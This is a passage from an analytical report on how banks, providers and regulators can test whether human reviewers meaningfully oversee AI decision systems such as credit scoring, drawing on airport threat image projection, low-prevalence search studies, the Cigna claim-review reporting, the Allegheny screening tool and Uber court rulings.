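The United States does not require equivalent approval before sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates when it suspects a defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on its Autopilot system might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update made the alerts more prominent and added checks on the driver. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in its investigation. In 59 of them, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the collision, long enough for an attentive driver to react.

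NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the remedy worked. Some updated cars had crashed, and NHTSA had concerns from its own preliminary tests. It also noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

The crashes alone don't prove that the update failed, because some of the two million cars would crash even if it had halved misuse. A fair test would compare crashes and ignored warnings per mile driven with Autopilot before and after the update, and check that the drivers and roads were similar. Still, NHTSA was right to ask separately whether the remedy was installed and whether it worked. The same two questions apply when a bank adds a warning about automation bias, especially if branch managers can switch the warning off.

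### Who tests whom

| Field | Who or what is tested | Task | Criterion | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | Usually at least 15 people per user group | All critical tasks, in simulated use | No serious error that a practical change could prevent | FDA, if the device needs its authorisation |
| Large aircraft | Trained pilots using the equipment | Flight scenarios, including failures | Pilots work safely and can manage foreseeable errors | Aviation authority |
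| Driver assistance, UN rules | The car, with a test driver | Driving while inattentive | The car warns in time and escalates | Type-approval authority |
| Autopilot recall, US | Cars already on the road | Everyday driving | The remedy reduces the risk from misuse | NHTSA |
| Credit scoring, AI Act | Not specified | Not specified | People can "effectively" oversee the system | The provider, then market surveillance |

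Credit scoring is regulated most like American cars, because in both cases the company judges its own product and the authority usually gets involved after the product is on the market. Providers of medical AI in the EU are better placed, because many already run usability tests for medical device law. They could produce evidence for Article 14 by adding cases in which the AI is wrong.

### Adapting the method to credit and hiring

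A loan officer confirming a refusal makes the same click whether the refusal is right or wrong, so an observer can't see the mistake as they could if a nurse connected the wrong tube while setting up an infusion pump. The software company would therefore need to test with prepared files that have known answers.

Discrimination is harder to test for because it may not be visible in any single file. Suppose 15 officers each review a wrongful refusal of an applicant with a foreign name, and 15 others review the same file with a familiar name. Nine officers in the first group accept the refusal and six in the second. Each of the 15 officers across both groups who accepted it might give a reasonable explanation in the interview, such as a short employment history. The FDA's practice of tracing every error to its cause would then produce 15 separate explanations and no finding of discrimination.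 The difference between nine and six could easily be chance, so only a comparison across many more decisions could show whether the name affected the outcome.

The company also has to decide which tasks are critical. The FDA can start from serious injury and death, which people largely agree are the harms to prevent. In lending, a wrongful refusal might deprive one applicant of a holiday and another of a home, and a bank may worry more about bad loans than about either. If the company lists only errors that cost the bank money, even a thorough test could miss the harm to fundamental rights that the AI Act covers.

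Another difficulty is that the provider doesn't test the deployer's own staff. Hospitals differ too, but doctors are licensed and pilots must qualify on the type of aircraft they fly, so a manufacturer can make reasonable assumptions about its users. Loan officers and recruiters have no comparable qualification. A software company might test its system with experienced credit analysts who have ten minutes per file, then sell it to a bank where new branch staff have ninety seconds.

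The provider could reduce this gap by stating in the instructions for use whom it tested, what training they had, how long they spent on each file and which errors they missed. The bank could then compare those conditions with its own. If its officers have less experience or less time, the provider's results are weak evidence of how they will perform, and the bank should run a smaller test with its own staff. Branch staff who see the customer and central staff who see only the file probably make different mistakes, so tests should treat them as what the FDA calls distinct user groups and cover both.

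Finally, the provider of a credit scoring system has no equivalent of the FDA to review its reasoning. The FDA encourages manufacturers to submit a draft test plan before they begin, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. A provider could get some of the same benefit by giving an independent auditor a plan that specifies the planted errors, the definition of success and the grounds for discarding a result. It could first run an FDA-style test with 15 officers per group to learn why they accept wrong scores, change the screen, and then run a larger randomised experiment to test whether the change reduced over-reliance.

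## Hidden test cases in live work

Loan officers expect errors in an exam or a simulated test. To find out what they do when they aren't expecting one, a bank could put a file with a known answer into their ordinary queue without telling them which file it is.

Airport security has used hidden test cases for decades, but the idea is older. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

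### Threat image projection

A baggage screener looks at X-ray images of bags and decides which ones need a closer check. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could employ someone for years without learning whether they would spot one. Threat image projection solves this by merging a stored X-ray image of a weapon, such as a gun, into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, a message explains that the weapon was fictional, and the screener checks the bag again without it. If the screener doesn't react in time, a message reports the miss. The system records each response and calculates a hit rate, the share of fictional threats that the screener caught.

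Another version inserts an image of a whole bag with the weapon already in it. The airport can remove unrealistic images in advance and insert images of harmless bags to measure false alarms. But this version works only if the screener can't see the real bags, because the bag in the image isn't on the belt.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets the EU requirements for these systems. As the text stood in January 2020, the screener must get no hint of a fictional image before the feedback message. Screeners log in with a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store their individual results for at least 12 months. Where the system inserts images of whole bags, the library must be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same one twice within 12 months. The national authority must regularly check that the images are realistic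 and the libraries up to date.

The regulation is still in force, and the current text on EUR-Lex also covers software that clears simple bags without human review. That software must not clear an image containing a fictional threat, so the test always reaches a person. A bank that lets its AI approve easy applications automatically would need a similar exception for its planted files.

At many airports, a screener whose hit rate on the hidden test images falls below the minimum has to retrain and pass an image interpretation test before returning to the X-ray machine, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

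### How far the scores can be trusted

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. They wanted to know how many fictional threats a screener has to face before the hit rate reflects the screener's skill and not just which images happened to come up.

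They measured this as reliability. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and 30% comes from chance. That is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for an individual.

| Reliability | Fictional threats needed per screener, first half-year | Fictional threats needed per screener, last half-year |
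|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The average screener faced 345 hidden test cases in half a year. By the end of the study, no screener had faced enough for a reliability of 0.9, and 82% had faced too few for 0.8.

The numbers rose because the average hit rate climbed above 90%, and when nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, chance has more influence on who comes out ahead. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at their job or had got to know the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, but each weapon appeared in four images taken from different angles. Even with a tenth of the images replaced every year, an average screener who stayed for all four years would have seen each weapon about four times.

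The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real weapons past the screeners, who caught 79% of them. Screeners with higher hit rates on fictional threats caught more of these weapons. If an average screener catches 79%, one whose hit rate on fictional threats is a standard deviation above average would catch about 85%. But hit rates were higher for fictional threats than for real ones, so a 90% hit rate on fictional threats does not mean that a screener would find nine out of ten real bombs.

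Earlier results were less encouraging. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found reliabilities of at most 0.58 for cabin baggage. A 2017 study by Stephen Mitroff and colleagues found a link with covert tests in one data set but not in another.

Screeners may recognise the fictional images because they look fake. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was much more common in images of loose items in trays (65%) than in images of bags and suitcases (8%).

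Artifacts in the test images seem to matter less than one might expect. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a study in which 83 other screeners searched the same images. They found weapons more easily when the weapons lay at an odd angle to the rest of the contents, but the paper estimates that correcting every such image would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

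The airport's system gave no usable false alarm rate, which is a more serious gap for anyone copying the method. It counted the ordinary bags that screeners rejected, but they rejected many of those for good reasons, such as a large bottle of water. Without a false alarm rate, nobody can calculate the screeners' sensitivity.

### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. If it applies to loan officers, an exam in which half the recommendations are wrong will considerably overstate their vigilance at a branch where the system errs once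 in 200 files.

Radiologists show the effect too. In ordinary screening in North America, only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe hid 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without in a hospital's normal workload, adding them over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

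Baggage screeners are also prone to missing rare threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for them, but determining how much of this is due to rarity requires a comparison with the same bags when threats are common.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was not significantly smaller in professionals than in novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift is probably somewhat inflated.

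For a loan officer, this would mean telling wrong recommendations from right ones as well at the branch as in an exam, but being less willing to act on a suspicion there. That reluctance is partly sensible, since frequent overrides can add more mistakes than they remove when errors are rare, but it is bad for customers who were refused by mistake.

The effect might be weaker at a bank, because loan officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got this feedback after each image. They also describe experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which the effect appeared only with feedback. The bank therefore can't estimate its live catch rate by adjusting exam scores with Wolfe's figures, and would have to measure it.

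### Planted cases change the work they measure

If people miss targets because they expect few of them, planting more should help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for a letter among similar ones. In one experiment, they looked for a T or an O, which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding displays that always had a target raised the share of targets they found in the ordinary displays from 69% to 74%.

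The benefit depended on which letter the researchers planted most often. For the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets, the catch rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. In another of the experiments, eye tracking showed that people looked more at shapes resembling the letter they had often been shown, which may explain the difference.

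The students in this study searched for letters, a task very different from lending. Still, a bank whose planted errors are mostly misread payslips should expect its officers to get better at finding misread payslips, and perhaps nothing else. Its hidden test would then overstate how well they catch other errors, such as a debt the system counted twice. The tests may also not improve detection beyond existing safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

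Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, especially on missed test cases, while Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every case makes people more reluctant to report a target. These are compatible because people who get feedback on every case mostly learn that there was nothing to find, whereas feedback on planted cases reminds them that errors exist. A bank could therefore reveal each planted error after the officer's decision and give no feedback on the rest of the queue.

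Designers still need to take care with the message that tells an overseer a case was not a test. When a screener raises an alarm and no fictional threat was present, EU rules require the airport system to inform the screener. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may take this to mean that the bag is safe. A loan officer who challenges a refusal and reads "This was not a test" might likewise drop the matter, even though the message means that the suspected error could be real.

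### Mystery shopping for reviewers

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has suggested something similar for people who review AI decisions. *Human review*, a page of the AI toolkit in the ICO's data protection audit framework, proposes "mystery shopping exercises" with "deliberately misleading information" to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. The page was still online in July 2026.

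Taken literally, the ICO's wording means that reviewers receive the misleading information if they disagree with the AI, which would test whether they stand by their decision under pressure. The ICO more likely means that an organisation should feed in misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees. Both would be worth testing, since an officer may spot a wrong refusal and then give in when the software confidently justifies it.

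The ICO lists mystery shopping under "Options to consider", so an organisation can meet the ICO's expectations without it. The page does not specify how many cases to plant, how often to plant them, or how to protect the people whose applications are involved. The ways it lists to meet the expectations include logging overrides with reasons, keeping caseloads manageable, and setting out a test plan with a sampling method and target accuracy rates.

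The ICO has since drafted separate guidance on automated decisions, and the consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026 (Mondaq, *UK Data Regulator Calls for Review of Automated Recruitment*). In a draft impact assessment for that guidance, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This is a good argument for moving mystery shopping from the optional list to the expected one.

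### Draft Annex 22 on medicine manufacture

The EU's draft Annex 22, which would add AI to its good manufacturing practice guidelines for drug factories, goes further in treating the human reviewer as something to test. Compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari writes in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) that a manufacturer may test a model less because a person checks its output, but then has to show that the person checks it consistently.

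Clause 3.3 covers models that give input to a human decision. If the manufacturer has reduced its testing of the model, the description of the model's intended use should include the operator's responsibility. The operator's training and consistent performance should be "monitored like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 adds that the manufacturer should keep records and that a person may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the model was tested.

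These clauses don't mention hidden test cases, but the comparison with manual processes suggests using them. EU rules for sterile medicines already require people who inspect vials by eye to requalify at least once a year, using samples with known defects. A manufacturer could similarly test the reviewer of an AI system on known errors, either openly or by mixing them into the day's work.

Article 14 of the AI Act contains no such provision. If it did, a software company that excused a weakness in its scoring model by saying that a loan officer checks every file would have to produce evidence about the officers. Bhandari finds this the harder requirement to meet, because manufacturers' teams are used to testing software but have much less experience proving that a human reviewer is consistent.

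The draft might still change. The consultation ended on 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February 2026 the European Medicines Agency said it expected a final text by the end of the year, but none had appeared by 4 November. The draft excludes generative AI from critical manufacturing uses, and the agency arranged a workshop for summer 2026 while it reconsidered that position (GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*).

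### Planting a wrong credit decision

Missing a fictional gun in a screening test harms no one, but a planted wrong credit decision can hurt someone if the refusal letter goes out. AESIA advises against using its forced error mode in live operation for this kind of reason.

One way the bank could reduce the risk is to change the recommendation on a real application, hold the officer's decision, and restore the correct recommendation before anyone acts on it. This is realistic, but the applicant waits longer, and a single software fault could cause a real wrongful refusal. The bank would also have to keep the planted recommendation out of the customer's credit record and any data the software company uses to retrain its model.

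The bank could also invent the applicant. This puts no real person at risk, but an officer who phones the employer will discover that the applicant doesn't exist. The airport has the same difficulty with whole-bag images, which work only if the screener can't see the belt. Invented applicants are therefore hardly usable at a branch where officers meet their customers. They suit central staff who see only files, though even these staff may notice if every test applicant has a suspiciously short credit history.

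Under the GDPR, employers can seldom rely on employees' consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse. The bank would need another legal basis and would have to tell officers that it collects these results. In Germany, works councils also have a say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. These rules don't require the bank to reveal which files are tests. The screeners whose results Buser and colleagues analysed knew that the airport monitored them with fictional threats. Knowing this may make people more careful, but it doesn't invalidate the results as long as the tests continue. If the bank ran them for one month before an audit and then stopped, the scores would be weak evidence of how officers worked during the rest of the year.

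It would also be unfair to discipline an officer over a handful of planted files. If an officer handles 40 files a day and the system is wrong once in 200, planting one more wrong recommendation per 200 files doubles the error rate but tests the officer only once every five working days. The officer would need 500 working days to reach 100 tests, roughly the number the airport needed for a reliability of 0.7 in the earlier years. If the bank planted errors in 3% of files, about the airport's rate, the officer would reach 100 tests in about four months. But wrong recommendations would then be almost seven times as common as they are without planting, and the test would no longer measure how the officer copes with rare errors.

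The conflict mostly disappears for groups. With 400 officers and one planted error each per week, the bank gets 400 results a week, enough to estimate a true catch rate of 60% to within about five percentage points. The bank could compare branches over a few months, and the software company could compare screen designs, without making errors common. Both should also plant some correct recommendations that look odd, such as an approval for someone with an unusual but well-paid job. Otherwise officers can improve their scores by overriding anything strange.

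### Errors that no single file reveals

Bhandari advised a drug manufacturer whose AI tool classified factory incidents by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. The reviewers didn't notice that one site had no high-risk ratings until they compared several months of results. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When the model didn't find terms it had learned, such as "sterile", it rated the incident low or medium, and some of those incidents should have been rated high.

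A hidden test would not have exposed this weakness. The quality team might have caught every planted classification that was obviously wrong and still approved the packaging site's incidents one by one. The same could happen at the bank if the scoring system slightly underrates applicants from one district. Each refusal would have a plausible explanation, and an officer who sees 40 files a day from all over the country would have no way of noticing the pattern.

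To test for this, the bank would have to plant a pattern instead of a single case and show it to whoever is supposed to look for patterns. Doing that in live work would mean mistreating hundreds of applicants. But the bank could lower the scores for one district in a copy of last year's decisions and give that copy to the team that reviews monthly results. If the team doesn't notice, the only remaining safeguard is the officers, who can't see this kind of error.

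## Records of real decisions, court cases and investigations

A bank can collect evidence about its overseers without planting errors, because its scoring system can record what happens to every file. These records cover ordinary days as well as test sessions and can go back years, but they seldom show what the right decision was.

### What the system has to log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically. The logs must help to identify risks, support the provider's monitoring after sale and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The Article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. For credit scoring, it doesn't explicitly require the provider to record who reviewed a credit refusal or how long they took.

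The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is meant to supply the detail. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without recording anything about the loan officer.

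The draft's general examples of events also concern the machine, such as changes in its inputs, accuracy or security status. Its contents list has a clause on the people involved in review, but only for biometric systems. Other clauses might cover overseers, including one on events that help the deployer monitor the system. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. An officer who confirms a refusal without opening the payslips would fit that definition well, but the provider would have to think of logging this.

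The draft is stricter about how long to keep logs. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must plan to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the affected person knows about it. A family that loses a house because it was wrongly refused a mortgage may take a year to find out why, so the Act's general minimum of six months could be too short.

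To learn anything about oversight, an auditor needs the recommendation, the officer's decision, the times the officer opened and closed the file, the documents they viewed and the software version. Most of this is easy to record. The bank cannot add it after a dispute has started, so it should check what the software records before buying it.

### Override rates and review times

The override rate is usually the first figure an auditor can calculate, but as employees A and B showed, an auditor can't use it to tell a good overseer from a poor one, even when the rate is very low. If the system is wrong once in 200 files, a perfect overseer overrides 0.5% of its recommendations, and so might an inattentive officer who occasionally overrides one for no good reason.

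The override rate becomes more useful once the bank knows roughly how often the system is wrong. Suppose experts recheck a random sample of files and find that 4% of the recommendations were wrong, while officers overrode only 1%. The officers then caught at most a quarter of the errors, and probably fewer, since some of the overrides were probably mistakes. Even a quarter may be low enough to require action.

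Review times can be stronger evidence because they don't depend on the system's accuracy. If a practised officer needs at least 40 seconds to compare the payslips with the form, an officer who confirmed a refusal after five seconds did not make the comparison, even if the refusal was right. A long review is much weaker evidence that the officer made the comparison, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else.

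Very short times can also have innocent explanations. The officer may have read ten files first and then confirmed them in a row, or refused an application immediately because the applicant was under 18. The log of opened documents would help separate these cases from careless ones. Even when the officer did skip the check, a short time doesn't show why. They may have trusted the score, or they may have had too many files to finish that day.

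Average review times can hide rushed reviews. An officer who spends five seconds on each of half the day's files and almost six minutes on each of the rest averages three minutes per file, which looks respectable. An auditor should ask for the full distribution of review times, and for the times on refusals separately.

Changes in override rates and review times over a shift are also informative. Suppose officers override 3% of recommendations in the first hour and 1% in the last, while the typical review time falls from two minutes to thirty seconds. If the software distributes files at random, the system should be wrong about equally often in both hours, so the officers' behaviour has probably changed. If the easy renewals always arrive in the afternoon, both drops may simply reflect easier files.

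An auditor can use decision times to choose which files experts should recheck. If the system errs once in 200 files, a random sample of 400 would contain only about two errors. Rechecking the fastest refusals instead shows whether officers who skipped the documents missed anything, though the result would not represent the whole queue.

### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

The best-known example of very short review times comes from health insurance. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the American newsroom ProPublica used the insurer's internal documents to show that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

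Cigna's PxDx software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that the insurer accepted for that diagnosis. Doctors then signed off on denials of the mismatched claims in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off on 50 claims took ten seconds. Nobody can read a patient's file that quickly. The figure is therefore very strong evidence that the doctors did not examine the claims individually, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

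Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. Patients could still receive a bill for a test they had thought was covered. If the software only matched codes, automation bias may be the wrong term, since the process required almost no judgment from the doctors and their signatures therefore added no protection.

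Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead, including the argument that their insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, so this one did not decide how carefully the doctors had worked or whether 1.2 seconds could ever be enough time for a review.

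The case suggests an inexpensive first check for a regulator. The bank can estimate the least time anyone would need to do the review its procedures describe, then count the decisions made in less time.

### A fault in a child-welfare tool

Occasionally a fault shows overseers wrong output in their real work, as researchers do on purpose in tests. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied such a fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect, and decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The default for the highest scores is to investigate, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to override it.

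A technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so some families' scores were too high and others too low. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones shown on screen to see whether screeners treated wrong scores differently from correct ones.

Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score misestimated the risk, even when disagreeing with it required a supervisor's approval. The researchers also found that decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so screeners were not simply ignoring it. They had other information, such as what the caller had told them.

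A bank could analyse a fault of its own in the same way. Suppose that for a month its system counts some customers' debts twice and wrongly recommends refusing them. The log might show:

| Applicants | Recommendation on screen | Correct recommendation | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by the fault | Refuse | Approve | 60% |
| Unaffected, poor finances | Refuse | Refuse | 90% |
| Unaffected, good finances | Approve | Approve | 10% |

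In this invented example, officers refused the affected applicants at a lower rate than applicants who deserved refusal, so they were noticing something that the recommendation did not contain. But they still refused them at six times the rate of comparable applicants with a correct recommendation. An auditor who saw only one of these comparisons could easily draw the wrong conclusion, because the first suggests that oversight worked to some extent and the second shows how much harm it failed to prevent.

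Both comparisons require knowing which recommendations were wrong, and an ordinary log doesn't record that. When a fault has produced wrong scores, recalculating them shows which recommendations were wrong. Nobody expected the errors, and real families or customers were affected, so the result is also less artificial than that of an exam.

The method has three limits. First, faults don't affect people at random. Double-counted debts affect only people who have debts, and officers may treat those people differently even without the fault. Second, the corrected score in Allegheny County was still only a prediction, so a screener who departed from the wrong score was not necessarily right about the family. Third, catching one kind of fault is weak evidence that overseers would catch others.

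A bank can prepare for an accident like this by storing the inputs and the software version with each recommendation, so that it can recalculate the scores when a fault comes to light. An authority investigating the fault should ask what the officers did with the affected files as well as when the software company fixed it. The American regulator did something similar after the Autopilot recall, when it asked whether the remedy had worked.

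### Uber's two reviewers

Courts have mostly examined human review under the GDPR, where the question is whether a decision was "solely" automated. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793). Software had flagged the drivers, and Uber said people had then made the decision.

On paper, two members of a risk team had to agree on a deactivation. Internal protocols also required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted this account in 2021. It treated the unanimous decision of two employees as meaningful human intervention, the Dutch law firm De Clercq reported.

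The appeal court reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, quotes its conclusion that the intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The judges relied on several facts:

- Uber's own privacy statement said that it used automated decisions to deactivate users it had identified as fraudulent.
- The messages to the three drivers were general and did not say what they had done.
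- Nothing showed that Uber had contacted them or given them a chance to respond.
- The risk team worked in Kraków, Poland, while the drivers worked in the UK.
- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had held a personal interview with him before deactivating his account, and his message described the conduct at issue. The court therefore found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

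The missing explanation matters most of these facts. The distance to Kraków seems the weakest, since a careful reviewer can read a file anywhere. The court found that Uber, which had the records, had not shown what the employees contributed, though it did not find positive proof that they had clicked through the cases without reviewing them. Figures on how often the team had cleared drivers the software had flagged would probably have helped Uber more than its protocols did.

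Uber continued to dispute the finding, maintaining that people had made the decisions and pointing out that the rulings concerned a few UK drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber adamant ‘meaningful human review’ exists following fresh calls*. The litigation over the information Uber owed drivers also continued, and the EU agency Eurofound reports that in October 2023 a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 for not complying with the April ruling.

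The case's main use to an auditor is as a list of things to look for. A bank is in a much better position than Uber was if it can produce a note of a phone call with the applicant, a refusal letter with specific reasons, and examples of officers departing from the score. But the court did not ask whether the reviewers understood the software's weak points or knew about automation bias, so a bank could pass this test and still have overseers who accept most of the system's errors.

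### When a credit score counts as the decision

A court case about credit scoring also tested human involvement. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when deciding on loans, and it argued that the bank made the decision. In March 2023 an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice disagreed. Biber explains that the adviser considered the score itself an automated decision if the lender, by consistent practice, "draws strongly" on it. The Court took the same view in December 2023.

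An auditor could use the bank's records to see how strongly officers draw on a score. If officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, their part in the decision looks like a formality. That refusal rate could count against the bank under the GDPR even if the score is excellent, because the question there is who effectively decides. It would prove little under Article 14 of the AI Act without evidence that some of the refusals were wrong.

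### The 2026 fine

Uber's largest penalty over automated decisions was an €824,990,000 fine from the Dutch data protection authority in August 2026. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions, and noted that the violations had stopped.

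The size of the fine makes the decision important, but it is less informative than the 2023 ruling about the quality of human review. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority therefore didn't have to decide how attentive a reviewer must be. Uber denies that permanent deactivations were automated, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). It has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

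A Dutch collective action may test the boundary further. The foundation WIE International alleges that Uber also sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement, but no court has yet ruled on these claims.

### What the UK committee considers meaningful

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the quality of human review in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that "the mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. The report's recommendations to the government are not binding.

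The committee's standard addresses automation bias more directly than the Dutch rulings do, because even a conscientious reviewer with full authority would fail it if the score had determined what they saw in the file. It is also harder to prove whether a reviewer met this standard. If the log doesn't record what an officer decided before seeing the score, it can't show whether an officer who agrees with the system reached that view independently.

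Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available. This condition is easier to check, because an auditor can look at the caseload, the approvals needed for an override and what happened to officers who made one. Crick also cites Ben Green, who argued in a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight that they often depend on people doing things that research suggests they can't do reliably. If Green is right, even a well-informed and independent reviewer may miss errors, so the bank should not treat the committee's conditions as proof that oversight works.

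### Proving automation bias in a single case

If a rejected applicant sues the bank and shows that the system was wrong and the loan officer accepted its recommendation, that proves over-reliance in one case. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision will rarely be enough to show that automation bias caused it, since establishing a psychological bias usually takes many decisions.

The experiments on wrong advice show how uncertain it can be whether the advice caused a particular mistake. In the pooled healthcare studies, wrong advice caused only about one in five of the mistakes that clinicians made after seeing it, assuming it never prevented a mistake. In the flight simulation with students, the same assumption implies that the computer caused about 93% of the misses when it failed to report an event. A court that knew only these rates, and nothing about the individual, would find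 that the computer more likely than not caused the mistake in the flight simulation but not in the healthcare studies.

This calculation depends on knowing how people perform without advice on similar files, which a bank may never have measured. The bank could re-enact the review with other officers, showing the wrong recommendation to only some of them. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too expensive and slow for most legal proceedings. They leave open whether cheaper standardised tests will become available and whether courts will give them weight.

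Criminal courts infer intent from what people did and the circumstances, and Laux and Ruschemeier accept that awareness could in principle be proven by similar rules. For now, however, they consider expert testimony the only viable way to prove it. An expert in behavioural psychology would review the conditions of oversight, including what the provider told overseers about automation bias, and check time stamps for signs of inattention. The expert would rely mainly on the provider's technical documentation and the system's logs.

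The choice of expert could influence the result. The EU's Court of Justice does little fact-finding itself and relies heavily on what the parties submit. In earlier cases involving uncertain science, it considered the experts' credentials and fields, and whether they worked for public or private institutions. A rejected loan applicant probably can't afford to hire a psychologist, unlike a large software company, which can afford several.

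A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children in the war that began on 28 February 2026, and it shows how hard it is to isolate one cause even after such harm. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies the targeting system Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Someone who accepts an old coordinate may be deferring to the machine, or may have had no newer information to compare it with. Outsiders can't tell which without a record of what that person saw and how long they had to decide.

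An expert at the bank would have more evidence. The log might show that the officer confirmed the disputed refusal after six seconds without opening the payslips, and spent about as long on each of the previous thirty files. That would be good evidence that the officer didn't check. To find out whether checking would have made a difference, the expert could look at similar files on which the system made the same mistake. If officers who opened the payslips caught it in eight out of ten cases and those who didn't almost never caught it, the applicant would have a strong argument. The expert would still need to interpret the comparison carefully, because the officers who open payslips may simply be better at the job.

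## Setting a pass mark

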